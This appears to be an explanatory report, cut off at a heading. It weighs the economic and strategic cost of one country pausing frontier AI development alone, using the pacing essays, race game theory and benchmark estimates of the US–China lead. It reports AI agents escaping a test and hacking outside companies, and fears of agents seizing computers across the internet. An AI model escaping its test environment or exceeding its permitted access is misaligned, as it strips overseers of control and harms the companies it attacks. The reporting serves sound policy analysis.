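# The economic and competitive cost to one country of pausing AI development alone

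## What is a unilateral AI pause, and how could it cost a country?

A unilateral AI pause occurs when one country halts or deliberately slows its AI development while its rivals make no matching commitment. The country might lose investment, productivity, exports, skilled people and standing relative to its rivals. The question applies to any country that builds or uses AI, but most of the debate concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time). No country has yet paused frontier development alone, so nobody has measured the cost directly.

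The dispute sharpened in the United States on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and in July a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked outside companies. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk had endorsed the essay and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company was considering a slowdown.

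Three days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium, telling reporters that with one "we will lose our edge to China". In the same remarks, he said that companies were free to slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). These statements are hard to reconcile, because if slower progress costs the country its edge, the edge shrinks just as much when companies choose to slow down as when Congress orders them to.

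Amodei also opposes a pause by the United States alone. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November, Amodei (2026) called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chance of China joining at "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Yang (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the news site DoNews, added that Amodei would back a worldwide, verifiable pause but thinks a worldwide slowdown is more realistic.

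The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the pause before the negotiations. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Even under this plan, the United States would resume development if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, though as slowly as it could without losing to China.

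It is uncertain whether China would read a pause as a sign of seriousness. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, industry analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no American company would really slow down, since each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. This is only weak evidence against Lifland's plan, because Ma was judging a call to slow down that came with demands for tighter limits on chip sales to China. Beijing might view an actual halt differently.

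In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents and expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The arrangements with China do not oblige either country to slow down, so an American slowdown would for now still be unilateral.

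### Four policies that people call a pause

Amodei calls his proposal pacing, which means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to use and sell AI. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In one step of his plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits among themselves, with global coordination as a further step. If those companies agreed on limits before China agreed to anything, that would be a mild unilateral pause by a group of countries. Amodei believes a coordinated strategy could gain time without giving up the American lead, but whether it could depends on how long that lead is.

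People also use "pause" for policies that stop different activities. A limit on training prevents developers from producing models stronger than the ones they have, but they can still sell their existing models, run them for customers and do small experiments. Anthropic imposed a version of this limit on itself in November, when it delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

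A cap on research limits what companies may spend on improving AI, either in money or, as Lifland favours, in compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models). Companies then develop ideas for better models more slowly, but they can use their spare chips to serve paying customers. A waiting period is a milder restriction that stops a company, for a set time, from using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks.

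These forecasts come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The comparison is also uneven, since the training delay happens once and the waiting period would recur. Still, if six weeks without a training run sets progress back a few days and repeated two-week waits set it back a month, the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays development.

A ban on use cuts firms and households off from some or all AI products, while laboratories could in principle go on training. The United States came close to a narrow ban like this in 2026, when the government applied export controls (legal limits on selling specified goods, software or knowledge to foreign buyers) to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The measure took them off the market for weeks, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).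 The seller of a banned model loses revenue at once, and so do businesses that had built the model into their work.

A halt to data-centre building limits the compute available in later years but does not affect current models or research. The pressure for it comes from American states and towns concerned about electricity bills, water and noise. State lawmakers are proposing restrictions at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Pennsylvania now requires developers seeking state permits to make legally binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to win local approval before the state will review their applications. Such rules slow construction without forbidding it. Trump has directed his warnings about China at both opponents of data centres and advocates of slower AI development, although refusing a building permit does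 not stop near-term training runs.

### The four layers of the industry

A country's potential losses from a pause depend on which parts of the AI industry it has. The industry has four layers: chips, data centres, models and applications. Each layer supplies the next.

American companies, Nvidia above all, design the most advanced AI chips. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, quotes Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, calling them the "keystone" of the American position. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips using Dutch machines, and South Korea supplies much of the memory that goes with them. China has its own chip designers and factories, but their technology is less advanced.

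The United States also leads in data centres, with China second and the Gulf states spending heavily to catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and attributes it to both their inventiveness and American export controls. Anthropic campaigns for those controls, so it is not a neutral judge of their effect.

The gap is narrower in models. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi, the United States is ahead in capability, while China is competing hard on cost, openness and distribution. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run on their own compute. Few other countries have a developer near the frontier.

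Applications are products people use, such as chatbots, coding tools, and the software that a hospital or bank builds on somebody else's model. American and Chinese companies are the largest here too, but a country can do well in this layer without chip factories or a frontier laboratory. Applications make up nearly all of the AI economy in most countries. A limit on training frontier models would cost such a country almost nothing, because it trains none, but a ban on use could cost it a good deal.

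### The channels of loss

A pause could make a country worse off in five ways:

- Investors who would have paid for data centres, laboratories and start-ups in the country might keep their money or spend it abroad.
- Firms and workers would get better tools later than they otherwise would, and would produce less in the meantime.
- Foreign customers might turn to a rival's products, which would lower the country's export share, its portion of world sales.
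- Researchers and companies might move to places where they could continue the work.
- Rivals might catch up or pull ahead in capability, and gain military and diplomatic weight as a result.

Some of these are absolute losses, which leave the country poorer than it would otherwise have been. Others are relative losses, which leave it worse off compared with a rival. The two can differ widely. Suppose that without a pause two countries would each have an income of 110, and that a pause lowers the first country's income to 106. Its absolute loss is 4. If the rival stays at 110, the relative loss is also 4. If the rival takes customers from the first country and reaches 112, the relative loss is 6. But if the rival had been learning from the first country's products and reaches only 107 without them, the relative loss is 1.

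*America First* argues that something like the last case could happen. If laboratories elsewhere depend on copying what American companies release, coordination among American companies alone might slow everyone down and preserve the American companies' lead. *America First* acknowledges that this is speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign release derives from capabilities already public in American models.

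American politicians talk mostly about what the country would lose relative to China. Mark Beall told a congressional committee in June 2025 that the country was in two AI races with China. He described the first, for commercial dominance, as a contest for an economic, military and geopolitical edge (Beall, 2025). Bessent likewise said that if China were to pull away on AI, "nothing else would matter". But much of the loss a pause might cause would reach Americans even if China gained nothing. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A fall in their price would make American savers poorer.

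### The cost compared with what?

The cost of a pause is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. A country can observe only one of these outcomes and has to estimate the other. There are good reasons to think that an estimate made by extending recent growth in a straight line could be too high or too low.

Growth without a pause might be much faster than in the past. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly accelerate economic growth. If so, a country would lose a lot with every month of delay. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it.

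Continuing development might also lead to accidents. The July incident did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could seize control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The expected saving from a pause is the damage multiplied by the amount the pause reduces its probability. If the damage would be $300 billion and a pause cut the chance of it from 10% to 5%, the expected saving would be $15 billion. Nobody knows the real probabilities. A pause in one country also prevents only the accidents that its own laboratories would have caused, though for the United States that share could be large. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, suspects that Chinese leaders see a rushed American release as the most likely source of an AI that nobody can control.

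Some pauses will happen whether or not a country plans one. After the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. In September, Gibson reported, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model for similar reasons. The government also acted against Mythos and Fable. If a planned pause averts a forced one, its net cost is only the difference between the two. American companies also face restrictions already. The Center for American Progress describes a secret, de facto licensing system for American frontier models that exempts Chinese open-weight models.

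The stock market might fall even without a pause. The blog Continuations concedes that a slowdown would probably set off a correction, but argues that a managed correction now is better than an unmanaged one later, when more debt will depend on AI. A pause would mostly bring forward a coming loss if shares are overvalued, but would cause the loss if they are not. The argument also assumes an enforced agreement between the United States and China. If a country slowed alone, its own market would fall while investors could still move their money to its rival.

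A country that does not pause may still lose the race. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in a commentary that when two countries are roughly level, each has to take seriously the possibility of losing, which lowers the expected value of racing. In the simplest terms, the part of a pause's cost that comes from the race equals the fall in the chance of winning multiplied by the gap in value between winning and losing. Claiming that a pause means certain defeat, while taking victory for granted otherwise, assumes that the chance falls from 100% to zero. From an even start, it can fall by at most 50 percentage points, so this part of the cost is at most half as large. LawAI would prefer the two sides to cancel the race together, and near parity supports that better than it supports stopping alone, since a country that is only level with its rival has no lead to give up.

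## What does the argument "if we stop, they win" assume?

Race framing is the view that countries are competing for AI supremacy and that any country that slows down will lose. Some people who accept much of this view also want AI development to slow down. In February 2025, nineteen months before he called for pacing, Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct". He reasoned that AI has so much economic and military value that both sides would keep developing it unless they saw very strong evidence of danger.

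Prasad and Welch make this argument at length in *AI Race*, a guest article for ChinaTalk responding to the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. They distinguish a definite race, such as a marathon, where only the order at the finish matters, from an indefinite race, which has no finish and endangers a competitor who falls behind at any point. They put AI in the second category, along with the battleship race before the First World War. A country that got transformative AI first could grow faster than its rivals, they argue, and a larger economy can make more weapons and replace more losses. They think even a short lag could be dangerous, because if Chinese leaders drew level with the United States and did not expect to stay there, they might attack Taiwan while they had the chance.

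Others do expect the race to have a finish. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei argued in his September essay that Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoided those risks, he wrote, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). On this view, a country that pauses alone gives up wealth and security and still faces the danger it paused to avoid, because someone less careful builds the same technology.

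The argument depends on five premises:

- The rival is racing for the same goal.
- The rival will not slow down if the other country does.
- The rival can overtake during the pause.
- Whoever arrives first gains a large and lasting advantage.
- The winner controls what it builds.

Each of the five assumptions is plausible, but the argument holds only if all five are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third. Even if one were false, a country that paused could still lose something, such as customers to a rival with no interest in superintelligence.

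### Is China running the same race?

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI at least as good as skilled people at almost any mental task). The national plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative promote AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. Chan said the industry is running several races at once: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them, and to build AI into physical products. One company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

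The spending figures are consistent with this. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A country that lacks the chips and capital for a race to AGI may say it prefers a different race, and it might change its mind if chips became plentiful.

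Some Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, already talk about AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used Alibaba's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence as an argument against a moratorium. But a company's ambition is not a national programme. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found that China was not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also found none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour cannot rule out a secret programme, but there is little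 evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence.

If the United States and China have different goals, how much the United States loses by pausing depends on what it pauses. Bauschard lists a dozen areas in which a country can lead, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and consumer adoption, and points out that one country need not lead in all of them. An American limit on frontier training would have little effect on Chinese robot makers. It would matter more to companies choosing between American and Chinese models, whatever Beijing's long-term aims.

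### Would China carry on, and could it overtake?

Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility to Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown and tighter chip controls. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai examined Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause, in which leading laboratories in several countries would stop together and verify one another's compliance. The centre saw the idea as part of a broader company strategy that also included defence work and lobbying. Chinese readers who see Anthropic this way are unlikely to copy an American pause just because Anthropic recommends it.

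A rival's plans can change in response to what others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and argue that one country's racing makes the other's more likely. Rendall and colleagues also think China might feel compelled to race if the story of a race took hold. Even Speaker Johnson, who rejects a moratorium, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping needed to "make commitments to one another", according to Reuters, which would make little sense if nothing could change China's behaviour.

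If China did carry on, it would still have to catch up before it could overtake. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the American lead, meaning the time a follower takes to match what a leader has already shown. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, thinks the lead allows a pause of more than a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, compute becomes a substitute for researchers, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If the American industry let China draw closer during a pause, it could therefore speed up again faster than China could.

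Parrack also considers how the slowdown could go wrong. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart, export controls might fail, or the United States might misjudge its lead and lose it by accident. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes the democracies' task as largely to avoid squandering their advantage. If chips matter this much, a pause on training that left the chip controls in place would give up less of that advantage than "if we stop, they win" suggests.

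Chan's testimony makes the compute advantage look less secure. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American ones despite the controls, probably through more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Distillation alone can bring a follower closer to a leader but not past it. Chan also credits Chinese researchers with real innovations, which could put their laboratories ahead.

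### How much would the winner gain?

Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version of the race argument: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The academic equivalent is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough for complete world domination. The reasoning is that AGI could do most work, including research, so the country that had it would pull ahead in technology and wealth and then turn both into military power. If AI also improved its own successors very quickly, a lead of a few months might become too large to close.

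Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring such dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and other sceptics who expect spies to carry the winner's secrets abroad. Bauschard adds that a country with a better model still has to obtain the minerals for drones, run the factories and train the units that fly them, and that a country with the second-best model may be better at all of this.

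Prasad and Welch claim that the income gap between the two countries could widen exponentially. That depends on whether the late starter ever reaches the same growth rate. Suppose two equal economies each grow by 3% a year without advanced AI and 6% with it, and one adopts it two years after the other. After those two years, the early adopter is about 6% richer. Once both grow at 6%, it stays about 6% richer, although the gap in dollars keeps rising. The proportional gap would keep growing only if the delay left the late starter with permanently slower growth, perhaps because the early adopter had captured its markets or denied it the technology.

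The risk of a Chinese attack on Taiwan is used to argue both for and against pausing. Prasad and Welch fear an attack if the United States falls behind. Bauschard cites a report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that China might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American AI effort, if it thought American companies were about to reach AGI. China could see an opportunity if the American lead were small, but it could also fear that it was running out of time to act if the lead were large. The danger of war is therefore a reason not to pause only if China would be more provoked by an America that was behind than by one that was far ahead.

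### Would the winner control what it built?

A country that won the race but lost control of its AI would not benefit from winning. Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or more. They also note that a government in control of superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI may escape human control but treating the same systems as controllable weapons when he discusses China.

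Aschenbrenner took the danger as a reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. But this makes the lead valuable because it lets the country slow down, and a country that treated every slowdown as a defeat would never use its lead that way.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another defence of racing, that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so a pause would hold back their work too. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that a pause in 2023 would have done little for safety research. Studying the models of that time, he wrote, felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. But he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would have plenty to study during a pause now,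 but they still couldn't test their methods on stronger models.

### Why both sides might race when neither wants to

Game theorists have studied what a government should do when the outcome also depends on its rival. Roussel and colleagues trace this work to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, each developer chooses how careful to be. More care means slower development, but the winner's level of care determines the chance of avoiding disaster. Competitors therefore cut back on safety, especially when winning is worth more. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can also increase the danger, because a developer that sees a close contest has more reason to take risks. In the model, disaster is no worse than total defeat, so a country facing total defeat has nothing to lose by taking risks.

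Opponents of a unilateral pause usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with these payoffs, where only the ranking matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | Country 3, rival 3 | Country 0, rival 4 |
| **Country races** | Country 4, rival 0 | Country 2, rival 2 |

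If the rival holds back, the country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the game is really a trust dilemma, because racing raises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so even a country that races alone does worse than it would under mutual restraint. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table gives this game. A country that trusts its rival to hold back will then hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. But if it expects the rival to race, it still does better by racing, because 2 is better than 0. This is therefore a good argument for a joint pause and for building the trust it needs, but not by itself for pausing alone.

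Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is generally in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They list five routes to catastrophe: AI that takes power for itself, a group of people using AI to seize power, a preventive war, smaller disruptions that accumulate until society breaks down, and a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Several of these could happen even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Their alternative relies on cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to change what the rival does, so it also requires more than one country pausing alone.

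### When would a country pause even if its rival raced?

Roussel and colleagues set out to find the point at which pausing pays even against a rival that keeps going. Their model has two countries, one of them possibly ahead, and each either races or pauses. Four quantities decide what they should do:

- The capability gap is how far one country is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much more a country gains by reaching superintelligence first than by reaching it second. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. At W = 0 the loser does just as well.
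- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries suffer it, whoever causes it, and it can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether it is possible at all. The greater the uncertainty, the less a head start or extra speed guarantees victory.

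Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins and no chance if a pausing country wins. A pause here means maximum caution, and a country that pauses can still win, though it is less likely to. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are highly uncertain.

From these assumptions they derive two thresholds for each country. Above the lower one, a country does better to pause if its rival also pauses. Above the higher one, it does better to pause even if the rival races. The formula for the higher threshold is

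C = 5.67 × W × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

where L is the country's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B is 0.15 divided by the uncertainty. Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything and the uncertainty is 0.1, the lower of the two values that Roussel and colleagues plot. The thresholds are then about 1.6 and 8.9. A catastrophe would have to be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good before either country would pause alone. If the uncertainty is 0.2, the higher threshold falls to about 2.2, because racing no longer improves the odds as much.

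The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, both countries race because the cost of catastrophe, C, is too low to deter them. With the figures just given, this happens when C is below 1.6. In *Trust*, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each country pauses if it believes the other will, and races if it does not. In *Safe Harmony*, where C is above 8.9, each country pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

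The fourth world, *Subversion*, arises when one country is ahead. If its lead gives it an 88% chance of winning at equal effort, it will pause against a racing rival once C exceeds about 1.4. The follower will not pause until C exceeds about 3.6, even if the leader already has. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome, but in the model the leader pauses in its own interest, because it prefers a greater risk of being overtaken to the risk of catastrophe.

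A stricter pause, in which the country gives up all hope of winning, makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers here are purely illustrative. The rival races whatever happens. If the country pauses, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If both race, it is 15%, and the country has a 60% chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. The two choices are then worth:

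- Pausing: 0.90 × (1 − W) − 0.10 × C
- Racing: 0.51 + 0.34 × (1 − W) − 0.15 × C

The 0.51 is the 60% chance of winning multiplied by the 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the 0.34 is the 40% chance of losing multiplied by the same 85%. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing is better only when C exceeds about 10.2. If the loser shares most of the benefits (W = 0.3), pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.4. Two governments that agreed on all the dangers could therefore make opposite choices because they disagreed about how much a country loses by coming second.

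The result depends just as much on how far one country's pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe. If the pause reduced it only from 15% to 14%, the threshold at W = 1 would rise from 10.2 to 51. A unilateral pause makes the most sense for a country whose own laboratories create much of the risk.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the thresholds, because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. Much of their evidence comes from American polls, open letters and the policies of the United States and Britain, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the danger. Two of the seven researchers also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. In their model, the countries choose once and the model stops when somebody succeeds, whereas real governments could pause, watch the rival and resume. The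 model also leaves out the option of continuing with more care, which is close to what Amodei calls pacing. Roussel and colleagues expect this middle course to be the best choice under very specific conditions.

### Does restraint invite exploitation?

Politicians invoke the AI race to oppose measures much milder than a pause. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety rules to win the race. Abiri argues that this belief rests on three false promises, that speed creates a durable lead, that rules slow innovation, and that an unregulated race makes a country safer. On the lead, Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On innovation, Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to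 create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. On safety, Abiri warns that each country's rush to build AI exposes all countries to the same cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI.

The obvious reply is that other countries will exploit one that holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the country that holds back alone gets nothing, and in Subversion, the follower races because the leader has slowed down. The shrinking gap that Abiri describes can also support this reply. If a lead disappears within months, racing gives little lasting advantage, but a country that stops will also lose its lead within months. Abiri's argument is stronger for clear safety standards, which let companies keep developing frontier models, than for a ban on training them.

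None of these models can show how much a pause would cost, because they assume the economic payoff. Roussel and colleagues fix the value of a safe win at 1 and let W take any value between 0 and 1, without estimating either from growth, exports or investment. Countries in their model also receive the whole payoff only when somebody builds superintelligence. A pause that cost a country billions of dollars in sales of ordinary AI products would therefore count as free, as long as it didn't change the final outcome.

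## How much of a country's lead would a pause use up?

If a pause delays the leading country by D months and its rival keeps to its own timetable, a lead of L months shrinks to L − D. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the American lead, which means keeping D below L. Both numbers are hard to estimate. Published figures for the American lead over China in 2026 range from under two months to about eight, and estimates of the delay from a given rule depend on which capability the forecaster is considering.

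### How is a lead measured?

Analysts usually measure a country's lead by how long ago it first had a model that scored as well on a set of tests as the follower's best model does now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's best current model. It is the better guide to a pause, because it is how long the leader could pause before the follower caught up. But it has to be forecast, so most published figures are for the backward-looking gap.

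The size of the gap also depends on the date it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model's score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi, and the gap had grown to 93 days. She Zongming (2026), in a Chinese-language commentary for the news site iFeng, dates Kimi's launch to 24 October, which would make the gap 53 days. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next strong release, and then it drops. To smooth this out, scaling01 also fits trend lines to each country's models.

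All these counts use public models, but laboratories have better ones they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer, which could add about a month to the true gap.

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. A statistical model estimates each AI model's ability from its results, accounting for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply its scores rise with ability, so the models need not all have taken the same tests. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging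 from four to 14.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reached a similar figure by a similar method. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

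### Why do the estimates differ?

CAISI found some of the widest gaps on its own private tests, which are harder to tune a model for but which outsiders cannot check. A commenter in the forum discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* gave two possible explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned its model for public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks. Or the gaps may reflect that an American agency ran the tests, since an unnoticed fault in how it ran a foreign model could tilt the result. The commenter leaned towards the first explanation but would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

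Public leaderboards show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Converting either percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A 3% gap could take a few weeks to close on a test where models are improving quickly, or a year on one where they have nearly reached the maximum score.

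Estimates diverged further after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had taken comfort from estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had now caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* A Mozilla study described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* still found a gap, and Mowshowitz's median guess in *On Kimi K3* was six months.

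Much of this spread comes from the choice of tests. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. But tests of AI agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. On Epoch's index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or about six by the trend lines. Its preliminary score was 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on this index, so the interval spans three or four months of progress. Epoch has rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model to give better-founded margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

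The gap also varies by subject. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 ranked first in writing code for web pages but scored only about 39% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the British and American testing bodies, found a wide gap in hacking. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that powers Chrome and never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

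*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write each benchmark for the models of its time, so a fixed set of tests gives misleading comparisons over several years. Raschka uses an index designed to keep a common scale over time, but it still measures only what its tests cover.

The right estimate of a country's lead depends on which loss it fears from a pause. If it fears losing software sales, the relevant lead may be the two or three months in everyday coding. The American lead in cyber operations seems to be longer, though the evidence comes from a small set of tests on one Chinese model.

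Forward-looking estimates of the lead are longer but less reliable. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about nine to 14 months. On Artificial Analysis's scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro has already passed Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rated almost level with Mythos Preview. This suggests that 11 months was too long, though it is not a direct test because the projection used Epoch's scale.

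### Is the lasting advantage in compute?

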